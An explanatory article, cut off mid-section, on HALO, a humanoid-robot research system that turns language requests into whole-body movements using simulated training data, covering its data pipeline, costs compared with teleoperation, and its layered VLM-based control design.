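# HALO: Apple's system for moving a humanoid robot through unfamiliar rooms

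## What HALO is and the problem it addresses

HALO is a research system from Apple that lets a humanoid robot carry out requests made in ordinary language while in rooms it has never entered before. The name stands for "Humanoid Autonomy, Learned in simulation, running Onboard". The system includes both the software that controls the robot and the pipeline that produces its training data. The robot is a G1, a humanoid that the Chinese company Unitree has sold since 2024. Apple's researchers added a wide-angle camera to its head and a Mac mini computer to its back.

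Suppose someone asks this robot to "sit on the chair" in an unfamiliar living room. The robot has to identify the chair, possibly with a sofa and a coffee table also in view, then walk to it and stop at a sensible distance. Next it has to turn around, so its forward-facing cameras lose sight of the seat, and lower itself backward until the seat takes its weight, which is 37.56 kg with the Mac mini on board. If the seat is a few centimetres from the position the movement was planned for, the robot may fall.

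*Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced HALO, splits this into two problems that both depend on perception. The semantic problem is identifying which object in view the request refers to. The physical problem is making contact with the seat at its actual position and shifting the robot's weight onto it without losing balance.

A backflip makes no such demands on perception, though it looks much harder and probably is harder for the motors. Engineers record or animate the whole movement in advance and train a controller to reproduce it. The floor is where the training assumed it would be, and there is no object to find. In principle the robot could do the backflip with its cameras covered, which is why Hu and colleagues call today's humanoids "agile but blind".

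*Deep Whole-body Parkour* (Zhuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides existing controllers into walking controllers, which sense the terrain but can do little except walk, and motion-following controllers, which reproduce complex skills without sensing the surroundings. Its system adds sensing to a motion-following controller so that a humanoid can perform dynamic movements on uneven ground. Work on the physical half of the chair problem was therefore under way before HALO, but someone still has to specify which movement such a controller should perform, and where.

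### The data bottleneck

The obvious way to teach a robot the whole task is to show it many examples. Each example needs a picture from the robot's viewpoint, an instruction, and a full-body movement that carries out the instruction in that scene. Five seconds of movement alone takes 5,400 numbers, because HALO represents it as 150 frames, each with 29 joint angles and seven numbers for the position and orientation of the pelvis. The movement also has to fit the picture. A perfect sitting movement is useless as a training example if the chair in the image is half a metre to the left of where the robot sits.

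Such examples have to be produced deliberately. Language models could learn from text that people had written for other reasons. Video is also plentiful online, but it does not include a record of robot joint angles. 周 (2026), in *苹果憋了近10年的人形机器人，最后用上了宇树*, a commentary from the Chinese outlet TMTPost, puts the public data on robots handling objects at a few hundred thousand hours. Language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, the word fragments they process.

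Robotics teams have mostly filled this gap with data collected by hand. In teleoperation systems such as ALOHA and TWIST, a person steers the robot through the task while a computer records everything. Capture devices such as UMI record a person's movements without a robot present. Either way, a human has to act out every episode, so an hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's time, plus the time spent on recordings the team discards. For an earlier project, Apple and several universities gathered over 25,000 human demonstrations and 1,500 robot demonstrations to train one control model, according to 9to5Mac's *New Apple study teaches robots how to act by watching first-person videos*.

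The price of 300 hours of teleoperation is a weak argument for avoiding it. HALO's training set contains 296 hours of movement. 周 gives a market price for teleoperation of about 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so the same number of hours would cost roughly 150,000 to 300,000 yuan, which Apple can afford.

The better argument for simulation is that it makes a large, varied training set easier to produce. To match HALO's training set with teleoperation, a team would have to get permission to use a thousand differently furnished rooms, then take a robot into each one and record there. A set ten times larger would take ten times the working hours. Hu and colleagues instead generate the rooms, movements and camera images on computers, with no person acting out the episodes, so the amount of data is limited by computing power. People still have to design each skill, though, and a robot that has only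 practised in virtual rooms may fail in real ones, a risk that teleoperation in real homes mostly avoids.

### The methods in plain words

HALO uses simulators, which are programs that calculate what would happen in a virtual world, to make pictures and to train balance. To make pictures, the simulator moves a virtual G1 through a furnished room and renders what its head camera would show. It does not calculate forces, so the virtual robot can make movements that would topple a real one. To train balance, a simulator also has to calculate weight, friction and the limits of the motors.

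The puppet-show data are used for imitation learning. A neural network receives a picture and an instruction and produces a movement, and training adjusts the network until its movements resemble those in the examples. This is the part of HALO limited by the data bottleneck, because it requires example movements to learn from.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error instead. The controller tries an action, a scoring rule rewards or penalizes the result, and over many attempts the controller shifts toward actions that score well. In HALO, the score rises when the robot stays close to the intended movement and falls when, for example, a foot slips or a joint reaches its limit. A real robot would break long before it learned anything this way. In simulation, falls do no damage, and thousands of robots can practise at once. The American company Figure, which trained its own humanoid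 to walk the same way, reports in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* that it simulates years of experience in a few hours.

Neither method would give the robot a broad idea of what a chair is. HALO gets that from a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text together and has learned from huge amounts of both, largely from the web. Such a model already associates the word "chair" with armchairs, office chairs and kitchen stools, so Apple's team did not have to build this knowledge from its own 300 hours of data. The team used models from the Qwen family, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops.

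The last term is zero-shot transfer, which means a system works in a new setting with no further training there. HALO claims to go straight from virtual rooms to real ones. To help with this, the team uses domain randomization, varying lighting, friction, delays and similar properties in simulation so widely that a real room looks like one more variation. "Zero-shot" applies here only to the rooms. The robot had no training in real homes, and nobody scanned or mapped the test rooms beforehand, but the engineers did measure the physical G1 and tune the simulated robot to match it.

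### Six skills and three layers

HALO has six skills, and the training data set fairly narrow bounds on each.

- **Go to an object.** The robot walks to a named target and stops near it. The training targets are a trash bin, a box, a basketball, an armchair and a standing person, each 2 to 4 metres away and in view at the start.
- **Sit.** The robot walks to a chair 1.5 to 3 metres away, turns around and sits down.
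- **Side-step through a half-open door.** The door stands open at 30 to 45 degrees, so the robot has to go through sideways.
- **Crouch.** The robot passes under a table 1.05 to 1.40 metres high in a deep stoop.
- **Crawl.** For tables between 0.70 and 1.05 metres high, the robot goes on hands and knees.
- **Push a box.** The robot walks up to a box about half a metre across and pushes it along the floor.

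None of these involves picking anything up. Apple's demonstrations also show the robot following a person, which reuses the walking skill with a moving target.

Three layers of software turn a request into one of these movements. The top layer, the orchestrator, is a VLM that processes an image from the robot's camera about once every two seconds (0.5 Hz). It breaks the request into subtasks such as "walk to the chair" and "sit", and determines when each one is done. About three times a second (3 Hz), the motion generator uses the current subtask and a new camera image to produce a motion plan, which covers the next five seconds of whole-body movement. The motion tracker follows that plan by sending target positions to the 29 joints 50 times a second (50 Hz). It corrects for the real surroundings using a depth camera, which measures distances, and proprioception, the robot's sense of its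 own joint positions, speeds and orientation.

HALO splits the work this way because of speed. Interpreting a request takes a large model, and HALO's orchestrator needs at least 0.7 seconds per decision on the Mac mini, far too slow to correct a stumble. The tracker is small and fast enough to keep the robot upright, but it can't identify objects such as chairs. All three layers run on the robot, although the orchestrator can call a larger model over the internet.

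Others used this arrangement before Apple did. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), whose Stanford and Caltech project *HomeBody* appeared two months before HALO, describe a VLM, a learned middle model and a fast controller as a common approach to humanoid autonomy. They ask whether the middle model is still necessary now that VLMs are so capable. In HALO, Hu and colleagues present a narrower combination as new, in which a tracker that uses a depth camera follows whole-body plans from a generative model and everything runs on board.

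### The announcement and its coverage

Eight Apple researchers wrote the paper, with Siyuan Hu as the first author and Vladlen Koltun as the last. They posted it on 4 November 2026, together with the code for generating the data, training the models and running them on the robot, so other laboratories with a G1 can check the results. An unrelated paper from March, also called *HALO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes a method of training humanoids to move with heavy loads.

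Chinese outlets covered HALO on 7 November, and English and Polish outlets followed on 9 November. Most led with its 91% success rate over 360 trials in six real environments. Some coverage made the robot sound more like an Apple product than it is. KMUG, a Korean site for Apple users, was more careful, explaining in *맥 미니를 탑재한 휴머노이드, 처음 보는 공간을 스스로 이동* (2026) that this was a demonstration of a research system and not Apple's own robot.

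Walking to a named object is only one of HALO's six skills, and arguably the least unusual. Sitting down and crawling under a table demand much more of the whole body and are better examples of what the project was for. AppleInsider's *How a Mac mini powers a staggeringly capable robot without human training* (2026) describes the achievement as navigating unfamiliar rooms. HALO is usually summarized as a Mac mini steering a robot through rooms it has never seen, after training in 1,000 virtual homes and without human help, but each part of that summary needs some correction.

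HALO works "without human training" only in the sense that it doesn't need teleoperation. *平均成功率91%！苹果研究团队披露机器人“大脑”进展* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经), correctly reported on the first day of coverage that people still have to write the prompts and design the key poses for every new skill, and that some of the movements come from videos or motion capture of humans. The crouching and crawling poses, for instance, started as phone videos of a person going under a table.

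The "1,000 homes" are the most misleading part, though the press is hardly to blame, since the abstract of Apple's own paper also uses the word "homes". Spider's Web's Polish article *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) describes a thousand virtual homes with different room layouts. According to the paper's appendix, the thousand training environments are single rectangular rooms, between 3.5 and 9.5 metres along each side. The generator's mix is 45% living rooms, 30% offices and 25% bedrooms, with no kitchens, bathrooms, hallways or stairs. Only the door skill needed more than one room, so the team generated a separate set of 966 scenes with two or more rooms for it.

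## How the training data are made without a robot

Apple's pipeline produces each training example for HALO by making a movement first, then finding a room for it, and finally rendering the camera view. This order lets the team put one movement into any room with enough free floor and render it again later with a different camera.

In an episode of "sit on the armchair", for example, the virtual world at first contains an armchair but no room. The program places a virtual G1 between 1.5 and 3 metres from the seat, within 70 degrees of straight in front of it. It then plans a path to a point 0.55 metres in front of the seat, treating the robot as a unicycle that can roll forward and turn but can't slide sideways. The path therefore curves roughly as a walking person's would.

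A researcher has already split the task into three segments, "walk forward", "turn around" and "sit on chair". The walk gets 20 waypoints along the planned path. The turn and the sit each last 50 frames (1.7 seconds), and the sit must end in a fixed seated pose. Hu and colleagues took that pose, the only part of the data that involved a robot, from a log of joint angles on a real G1.

### Generating the movement

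The movement comes from KIMODO, a model that NVIDIA released in March 2026. KIMODO uses diffusion, a method known for generating images, to generate body poses. NVIDIA's researchers added random noise to recordings of human movement and trained a neural network to recover the originals. To make a new movement, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network 100 times by default, removing some noise each time until a plausible movement is left.

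A text prompt such as "a person sits down" can't put the robot on a particular chair. *Kimodo* (Rempe, Petrovich and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the user fix parts of the movement in advance, such as a waypoint on the floor, the position of a hand, or a keyframe (a whole-body pose at a given moment). Before each pass through the network, the program overwrites the corresponding noisy values with the fixed ones. The network then fills in the rest of the movement.

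The user can also set how strongly the text and the fixed parts affect the result. The network makes one prediction from the text alone (D_text), one from the constraints alone (D_constr) and one from neither (D₀), and the program combines them:

prediction = D₀ + w_text × (D_text − D₀) + w_constr × (D_constr − D₀)

Each bracket is the difference that the text or the constraints make, and a weight above 1 amplifies that difference. Apple sets both weights to 2, KIMODO's default.

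With a human skeleton, KIMODO's movements miss a full-body keyframe by 3.2 cm on average and a waypoint by 3.6 cm. In a separate test, the feet slid at 3.9 cm per second when they should have been still, compared with 2.2 cm per second in the motion-capture recordings. Rempe and colleagues reduce the sliding by having the model predict the body's path across the floor before the limbs. When they tried a network that predicted both at once, the sliding almost doubled and the keyframe error tripled.

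HALO calls KIMODO three times for a sitting episode, once per segment. Rempe and colleagues note that KIMODO may perform poorly on a prompt with several actions in a row, and that separate prompts can work better. Each later segment starts from the last frame of the previous one, and the program blends three frames on either side of the join.

HALO uses KIMODO only to make training examples, from which a different network learns to produce movements from camera images. HALO doesn't run KIMODO on the robot because KIMODO takes 2 to 5 seconds to produce one movement on a desktop graphics card and needs the coordinates of the chair. The data-generation program has those coordinates because it put the chair there, but a robot in an unfamiliar living room has only a camera image. *Kimodo-Policy* (2026), a later paper on robot control, adds that generating a movement to order doesn't determine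 how a robot should change its actions as the scene changes.

### Filtering out bad movements

KIMODO does not calculate weight or friction, so some of its movements are impossible. A foot may slide along the floor or sink into it, or both feet may hang in the air. For sitting, Apple's program runs 33 checks on each candidate movement. It works out the position of every body part from the joint angles, then looks for problems such as sliding feet, hops, odd pauses, a torso that leans too far and a final seated height that doesn't match a chair. To pass, a candidate must meet all 23 "hard" checks and have a weighted score of at least 0.75.

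The program generates 16 walks at once, keeps the best, and adds a turn and a sit. If the turn or the sit fails after two retries, the program starts again with new walks, for up to six rounds. After that, it keeps the best attempt, even if that attempt fails the checks.

This last rule lets many flawed movements through. Only 77% of the 50,000 sitting episodes passed all the hard checks, according to the appendix, although Hu and colleagues describe the filter in the main text as discarding invalid movements. The training set contains 25,349 of these episodes, spaced evenly across the 50,000, so about 5,800 of them probably fail at least one hard check. The door episodes had no filter. The rule was stricter for crawling and crouching, where the program dropped an episode if none of its 20 candidates passed a set of 21 checks.

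The effect of the flawed examples is unknown because none of Apple's controlled experiments changes the filter. The motion generator learns by imitation, so it could reproduce the foot sliding in those examples, which the motion tracker would then have to correct on the physical robot.

### Finding a room

Apple made its virtual rooms with Infinigen Indoors, an open-source generator from Princeton University. *Infinigen Indoors* (Raistrick, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of furniture, appliances and other objects that the software builds from rules, so nobody has to scan or model each one. The user writes a second set of rules, in a small special-purpose language, for how the objects should be arranged, and a solver searches for the layout that best satisfies them.

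Apple's team tried to generate 1,200 rooms. The furniture solver hung or crashed on 22 of them, which left 1,178. The team used 1,000 for training and held out the other 178, 100 of which are used in its simulated tests. Each room contains 20 to 80 objects, up to two rugs, two or three windows and one of four floor materials. The separate scenes for the door skill come from the same generator.

Generating rooms is slow. *Sceniris* (2025), a paper that presents a faster generator, reports that Infinigen takes up to ten minutes to generate one living room and describes this as too slow for large datasets. Apple's rooms took far longer. Generating them took 26 hours on up to 300 GPUs, the processors used for this work, which is at most 7,800 GPU-hours in total, or 6.6 per room.

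The team saved effort by reusing rooms. Excluding the door skill, the training data contain about 133,000 episodes set in 1,000 rooms, or roughly 133 per room. More rooms might not have helped much, since training on 100 rooms gave nearly the same success at sitting as training on 1,000.

To place the sitting episode, the program moves the robot's path and the armchair together as one rigid piece. It divides the floor into 10 cm squares and tries up to 800 free squares and 24 facing directions. It accepts the first placement where the chair fits and the robot's pelvis stays at least 35 cm from any obstacle along the whole path. This check covers only the pelvis, so an outstretched hand could pass through a lamp. For the door skill, the program lines the movement up with the doorway and removes any furniture in the way, so the robot never practises with a cluttered doorway.

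### Rendering the camera view

The program then replays the movement in the room and renders the view from a virtual copy of the robot's head camera, with the same fisheye lens and 25-degree downward tilt.

The most realistic way to render these images is path tracing, which simulates rays of light as they bounce around a room. Each frame took 13.2 seconds in Blender, a free 3D graphics program, so rendering all 32 million frames in the training set would take about 117,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 20 days on 250 GPUs. The team would have to repeat the rendering every time it changed the camera. NVIDIA's robot simulator Isaac Sim uses a faster method that takes only 56 to 87 milliseconds per frame, or roughly 500 to 770 GPU-hours in total.

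Apple's team got most of the realism with less computation by baking the light, which means calculating a room's lighting once and storing the result on its surfaces. Blender first calculates how much light reaches each point on each object, both directly and after bouncing off other surfaces, and saves this as a texture. It then path-traces eight views of the room and uses them to correct the parts of the textures visible in those views. Finally, it replaces every material with one that glows in its stored colours, so a fast renderer can display the room without calculating the light again. Baking takes 38.5 minutes for a typical room on one GPU, or about 760 GPU-hours for all 1,178 rooms.

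A painted surface looks the same from every angle, while a real reflection shifts as the camera moves, so the team made all the wooden surfaces matte. This halved the error in a test room. The team also left out the ceilings because closed rooms came out too dark. With the camera tilted down, a ceiling would only appear near the top edge of the image anyway.

Hu and colleagues measured the error by comparing baked images with path-traced images of the same view, pixel by pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The median difference was 2.0 levels on the eight views used for correction and 3.8 levels, or 1.5% of the scale, on 16 other views. The second figure is fairer because those views were not used for correction. Path tracing is slightly random, so even two path-traced images of the same view differ by about 1 level. Most of the remaining error comes from glass, mirrors and screens.

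Baking loses little compared with path tracing by these numbers, but they don't measure how close either method comes to a photograph of a real room, which matters more for a robot that has to work in one.

The team tried to cover that gap by varying the images. For sitting, doors and box-pushing, it changed the exposure, contrast and tint of the finished images and added motion blur and sensor noise. For the other three skills, it instead varied the colour and brightness of a dome of light around the scene. Neither method can move a lamp or change where shadows fall within a room, so that variety has to come from the number of rooms.

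### The finished training set

The result is 162,698 episodes with a total length of 296.3 hours. Hu and colleagues break it down by skill:

| Skill | Episodes | Hours | Average length | Source of the key poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sit | 25,349 | 50.0 | 7.1 s | Joint log from a real G1 |
| Go to an object | 50,000 | 47.1 | 3.4 s | Standing pose |
| Side-step through a door | 29,207 | 50.0 | 6.2 s | Poses edited by hand |
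| Crawl | 19,066 | 50.0 | 9.4 s | Phone video |
| Crouch | 19,369 | 49.2 | 9.1 s | Phone video |
| Push a box | 19,707 | 50.0 | 9.1 s | Motion capture |

The instructions in the training set vary much less than the rooms. Each of the 162,698 episodes uses one of ten fixed instructions, such as "push box" or "sit arm_chair". Five are for walking, one for each possible target, and each of the other skills has one. HALO's ability to handle ordinary requests therefore has to come from its vision-language models, which learned language from other data.

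Only sitting needs several calls to KIMODO. Walking to an object, crawling, crouching and going through a door take one call each. For pushing a box, KIMODO generates only the walk up to the box. The push is a motion-capture recording of a person pushing a 46 × 50 × 56 cm box, and the program joins the walk to the push with a transition of about ten frames. The training set has nearly 20,000 push episodes, but they differ mainly in the approach and the room, and hardly at all in the push.

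The program can recreate any episode from a random seed and a short record of where it placed the movement, so the data are fairly easy to revise. For example, the first version of the person-following data contained only one virtual human, and the team later re-rendered the same episodes with many different ones.

### What an hour of data costs

Apple needed 250 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 48 hours to make the training set. That is 12,000 GPU-hours, or about 40 GPU-hours for each hour of data.

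In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the whole training set would cost about $33,000 to $42,000, or $111 to $143 per hour of data. At Amazon's price of $5.97 per GPU-hour for prepaid blocks, listed in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), it would cost about $72,000.

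The total could also be higher because Hu and colleagues don't say whether the 48 hours include generating the rooms. If the hours don't include it, generating the rooms adds as many as 7,800 GPU-hours, and an hour of data costs as much as $183 even at the lowest of these prices.

Teleoperated data sell for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour in China, or roughly $70 to $140 at about seven yuan to the dollar. HALO's simulated data cost about as much as the more expensive teleoperated data.

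However, the market price may be lower than the cost of teleoperation. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), published by the newsletter Inside China's Machine, estimates that cost using figures from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot. Each robot needs at least one full-time operator. Recordings last about ten seconds, and at a comparable training site in Shandong, failed attempts don't count toward the operator's quota. One robot at a busy AgiBot station produced about 36 minutes of data per day, but the average across the whole facility was less than 7 minutes per robot. An hour of data therefore takes 13 to 16 hours of work at the busy station's rate, and 68 to 86 hours at the average rate.

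Including wear on the robot, the newsletter's estimate is 740 to 890 yuan per hour of data in the good case and about 4,000 to 4,800 yuan in the average case. The average case is roughly $570 to $690, several times the cost of HALO's data. The estimate is rough because it relies on press reports about one company and assumes that robots last three years.

Teleoperation would also cost more in the United States. Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, a guide from a company in the business, lists operators' wages as $20 to $50 an hour, plus 30 to 40% in employment costs. At the low end of both ranges, 13 hours would cost about $340.

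Simulation looks even better when a team wants more data for an existing skill. Generating and rendering 50,000 sitting episodes took 9 hours on 250 GPUs. Each hour of data took about 23 GPU-hours, or $63 at the lowest October price. The rooms and prompts already existed, so this figure covers only the extra episodes.

GPU prices have been rising, though. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Such increases can raise costs for a team that depends on computing power for its data.

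An hour of teleoperation also provides real camera images and movements that are physically possible because a real robot made them. An hour of HALO's data has neither, and HALO has to make up for this with a separate round of training in which the tracker learns to balance. A comparison of prices per hour leaves out the cost of that training and the salaries of the people who built the pipeline.

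### The human work that remains

Hu and colleagues describe the amount of data as "bounded only by compute", which is true of generating more episodes of an existing skill. Apple could generate 500 hours of sitting data instead of 50 without anyone having to act anything out or write a new prompt.

For a new skill, people still have to write prompts, design key poses and divide the task into segments. For crawling and crouching, software turned the phone videos into 3D poses and fitted them to the G1's body, and then someone edited the poses by hand. The checks also differ between skills, so someone has to decide what counts as a bad crawl or a bad sit.

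Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit but don't say how long a skill takes to design. A few days per skill would be little work compared with collecting 50 hours of data by teleoperation, but months of adjustment per skill could wipe out the savings in effort.

The tools Apple used also took a good deal of human work to make. Rempe and colleagues trained KIMODO on 700 hours of studio motion capture, more than twice the length of HALO's whole training set. The recordings came from 170 people, and human annotators wrote the descriptions. NVIDIA advertises the G1 version of KIMODO as a quicker and easier source of robot data than teleoperation. That is fair for someone who downloads the finished model, because the motion capture is already done, whereas a teleoperation team has to record again for each new dataset.

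Apple can increase only the number of episodes and rooms for its six skills without human work. More of these may not be what it most needs, since going from 100 to 1,000 rooms added little. A more useful robot would need more skills, and adding those still takes people's time.

Some skills, such as grasping a cup or turning a door handle, would take much more than a new prompt and a few poses to add. KIMODO's training recordings cover the body but not the fingers, so the pipeline has no source for these movements. Apple would need either another generative model or recordings of people using their hands.

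## From a spoken request to a plan of movement

The robot carries two computers. A Mac mini with an M4 Pro chip and 64 GB of memory sits in a protective case on its back and runs the orchestrator and the motion generator. The motion tracker runs on a Jetson Orin NX, a small NVIDIA computer that comes with the G1. A network cable connects the two, and the Mac mini draws power from the robot, so the robot can walk around without an external cable.

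A standard G1 is about 1.32 m tall and weighs 35 kg, according to *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026), a study of safety software for the same robot. Apple's additions add roughly 2.5 kg.

The orchestrator and the motion generator use the colour camera on the robot's head, an OAK-1W. It covers about 120 degrees from side to side (128 according to the paper's appendix), so it captures much of the room ahead despite its downward tilt. The tracker uses a separate depth camera, a RealSense D435i that comes with the robot and points down at the area in front of it.

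The tracker has its own computer, so a slow decision on the Mac mini can't delay the 50 commands per second that keep the robot upright. If a new motion plan is late, the tracker follows the rest of the last five-second plan. The programs on the two computers keep only the newest message they receive, so a program that falls behind continues from the robot's latest state instead of working through a backlog.

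### Turning a request into steps

The orchestrator is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a vision-language model that Alibaba's Qwen team released for public download in April 2026. It has 35 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To run faster, the model is divided into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

All 35 billion parameters still have to fit in memory. At 16 bits each, a common format, they would take up about 70 GB, more than the Mac mini has. Apple's team uses a 4-bit version, which needs about 17.5 GB and may be slightly less accurate.

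Alibaba Cloud reports that the model scored 92.0 on RefCOCO, a test of finding an object in a photograph from a phrase that describes it. The orchestrator has a similar task, but its images come from a fisheye camera that points partly at the floor.

The orchestrator, a model that Apple did not train for this robot, gets all its information about the robot's abilities from a written prompt that lists 11 subtasks. Nine are movements: walking to a chair, a box or a person, following someone, sitting, crouching, crawling, side-stepping through a gap and pushing a box. The other two, standing and holding a pose, don't need the motion generator. The prompt describes when to use each subtask and what its completion looks like. Pushing a box, for example, is complete when "the box has visibly moved".

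The motion generator also learned to walk to a trash bin and a basketball, but the orchestrator's list has no subtask that matches a request to go to either one.

The orchestrator receives each request along with the prompt and the newest image from the head camera. It outputs a plan of up to eight subtasks and a one-sentence reply to the person. The plan has to follow a fixed format in which every step names a subtask from the list. The model can still pick the wrong subtask, but it can't add a step such as "open the fridge", which the robot can't do.

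The model takes the request as text. Hu and colleagues don't describe any speech recognition, so another program would have to transcribe a spoken request first.

### An example with three steps

Hu and colleagues use the request "Crouch under the table, then sit on the chair" as their example. The plan adds walking to the chair between these two actions. This step follows from the descriptions in the prompt. Sitting requires a seat directly ahead with a clear path, and the entry for walking to a chair includes the note "Use before sit".

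While the robot carries out a step, the orchestrator checks on it again and again. For each check, it receives the original request, the plan with the status of each step, the current camera image, the height of the robot's pelvis and the direction the robot is facing. It then selects one of six actions:

- **Complete the step** and go on to the next one.
- **Retry the step** if the robot stopped early and the goal is still ahead.
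- **Insert a subtask** if something blocks the current step, then resume.
- **Rewrite the plan.**
- **Ask the operator** if the target is out of sight or the scene is ambiguous.
- **Finish** the whole task.

This relies on tool calling, in which a language model responds with a named command that another program can carry out. NVIDIA's catalogue page for the model, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, lists tool calling as a key capability.

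In the example, the robot's pelvis is low while it passes under the table. Under the prompt's rules, the orchestrator can't complete a step until the robot has stopped and returned to a stable pose, so it must wait until the robot is upright on the far side. It can then complete the crouch step and start the walk, which should end about a metre in front of the chair with the chair in view. At that point the pelvis is about 0.78 m above the floor, its height when the robot stands.

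The pelvis height is probably most useful for the last step, because the head camera points forward and can't show the seat under the robot. In the Apple team's trials, a successful sit had to leave the pelvis between 0.35 and 0.68 m above the floor.

The orchestrator can also add steps the person left out. If someone asks the robot to sit on a chair and a table is in the way, the plan can start with a crouch. If the obstacle only becomes clear during the walk, the orchestrator can add the crouch then.

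The messages to the orchestrator don't include earlier images, so the only record of a chair that the robot passed a few seconds ago is its mention in the plan. None of the 11 subtasks makes the robot turn around and search for a target, which contributed to failures in the chained tasks.

### Only fixed phrases reach the motion generator

The orchestrator is the only layer that handles free-form language. For each subtask, it sends the motion generator a fixed phrase, and most of these phrases differ slightly from the ones in the training data:

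| Subtask | Phrase sent to the motion generator | Phrase in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a chair | walk to the chair | walk to armchair |
| Walk to a box | walk to the box | walk to box |
| Walk to or follow a person | walk to the person | walk to man |
| Sit | sit down on the chair | sit arm_chair |
| Crouch | crouch under the table | crouch under the table |
| Crawl | crawl under the desk | crawl under the table |
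| Side-step | side-step through the narrow gap | Go through the half-open door |
| Push a box | push the box | push box |

Hu and colleagues also state that the orchestrator converts each request into one of the training phrases, but only the phrase for crouching is the same in both lists. The mismatch probably matters little, because a model trained on huge amounts of text should produce similar results for "push box" and "push the box". The phrase for side-stepping changes more and no longer mentions a door. None of Apple's controlled experiments varies the wording, so its effect is unknown.

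The lack of detail in the phrases is a bigger limitation. Suppose someone asks the robot to sit on "the white chair by the window" when two chairs are in view. The orchestrator may identify the right one, but the motion generator still receives only "sit down on the chair", with no information about that chair's colour or position.

Hu and colleagues say the top two layers determine which chair the robot should use, but the published phrases give the orchestrator no way to specify one chair among several. The robot will therefore go to the right chair only if it is the only one in view or the motion generator happens to head for it.

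Fixed phrases simplify the motion generator's task, because it had to learn only ten instructions. It also never receives the person's own words, so unusual wording can't make it produce an unusual movement.

### From an image and a phrase to a movement

The motion generator consists of an encoder, which processes the image and the phrase, and a decoder, which produces the motion plan.

The encoder is Qwen3.5-2B, a smaller vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. The program first shrinks the camera image from 1280 × 800 pixels to 224 × 224, about a twentieth as many. The encoder then represents the image as 64 tokens and the phrase as up to 96 more. Each token is a list of 2,048 numbers, according to Qwen's page for the base version of the model. HALO passes the numbers from the model's last layer to the decoder, without having the model write any text.

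Apple's team kept the encoder frozen, so training did not change its parameters and it keeps what it learned from the web about chairs, boxes and people. The team trained only the decoder and the small layers that connect it to the encoder. Together these have 49.3 million parameters, about 2.5% as many as the encoder.

Freezing the encoder also saves computation, because its output for a given image and phrase never changes. The team could calculate that output once, store it and reuse it on every pass through the training data. But a frozen encoder provides less precise information about where things are, as the engineers noticed on the physical robot.

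The decoder is a diffusion transformer. A transformer is a network whose tokens exchange information through a process called attention. In HALO's decoder, each of the plan's 150 frames is one token, made from the frame's 36 numbers.

The decoder processes these tokens in eight blocks. Each block first combines information across frames, which helps keep the movement consistent over time. For instance, a foot that leaves the ground in one frame should come down in a later one. The block then adds information from the encoder's output, so the walk can head for the chair in the image.

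The plan gives the position of the pelvis relative to where it starts. A plan to walk forward two metres is therefore the same anywhere in the house, and the robot doesn't need a map.

### Flow matching

A robot can walk to a chair in many good ways, starting with either the left foot or the right, for example. A network that directly predicts one movement can average the possibilities, and the average of a left step and a right step may be a shuffle. The decoder instead starts from random noise and turns it into one particular movement. When Apple's team replaced this method with direct prediction, the success rate for sitting fell sharply, though partly for other reasons.

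The method is called flow matching. For each training example, the program takes a clean motion plan, x₁, and an equally large set of random numbers, x₀. It then draws a number s between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x_s = s x₁ + (1 − s) x₀

At s = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at s = 1 it is the clean plan. The decoder receives the mixture, the value of s and the encoder's output, and predicts the velocity, x₁ − x₀, which is the direction and distance from the noise to the clean plan. Training adjusts the decoder to reduce the squared error of this prediction.

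Take a single number in the plan, such as the angle of one knee in one frame, after rescaling. If the clean value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and s is 0.25, the mixture is

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1

The correct velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Three quarters of the way from noise to plan remains, so the endpoint is −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, which matches the plan.

On the robot, the program starts from noise because it has no clean plan. It runs the decoder 15 times, and each time adds one fifteenth of the predicted velocity to the numbers. If the decoder predicted a velocity of 1.2 every time, the value in the example would rise by 0.08 per step, from −0.4 to 0.8.

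In practice, the decoder's predictions become more specific as a plan takes shape. The starting noise contains no clue about which foot should go first, so the best first prediction is an average over many possible plans. If the decoder went from noise to a plan in a single large step, it would produce only that average.

According to *StocBench* (2026), a paper that compares generative methods, flow matching needs relatively few steps because each training example defines a straight path from noise to data at constant speed. This makes the paths during generation straighter, so a program can follow them in larger steps. Each step takes one run of the network, and HALO takes 15 steps, compared with KIMODO's 100.

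Apple's team drew s from a distribution weighted toward cleaner mixtures, with about 65% of values above 0.5. It trained the decoder for 50 passes over 31 million samples, nearly one for every frame in the training set, on 64 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. With 5,120 samples in each batch, that comes to about 303,000 parameter updates.

### Joining one plan to the next

The motion generator produces a new plan about three times a second, so the robot carries out only a small part of each plan before the next replaces it. Each plan takes about 155 milliseconds to compute, and the robot keeps moving during that time, so it is no longer in the pose it had when the camera took the image.

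One solution is to stop and wait for each plan. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) studied this with robot arms in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*. The pauses slowed the arms and changed how they moved, which put them in situations unlike those in their training data. Waiting is riskier for a humanoid because, unlike an arm, it may fall over if it stops in the middle of a step.

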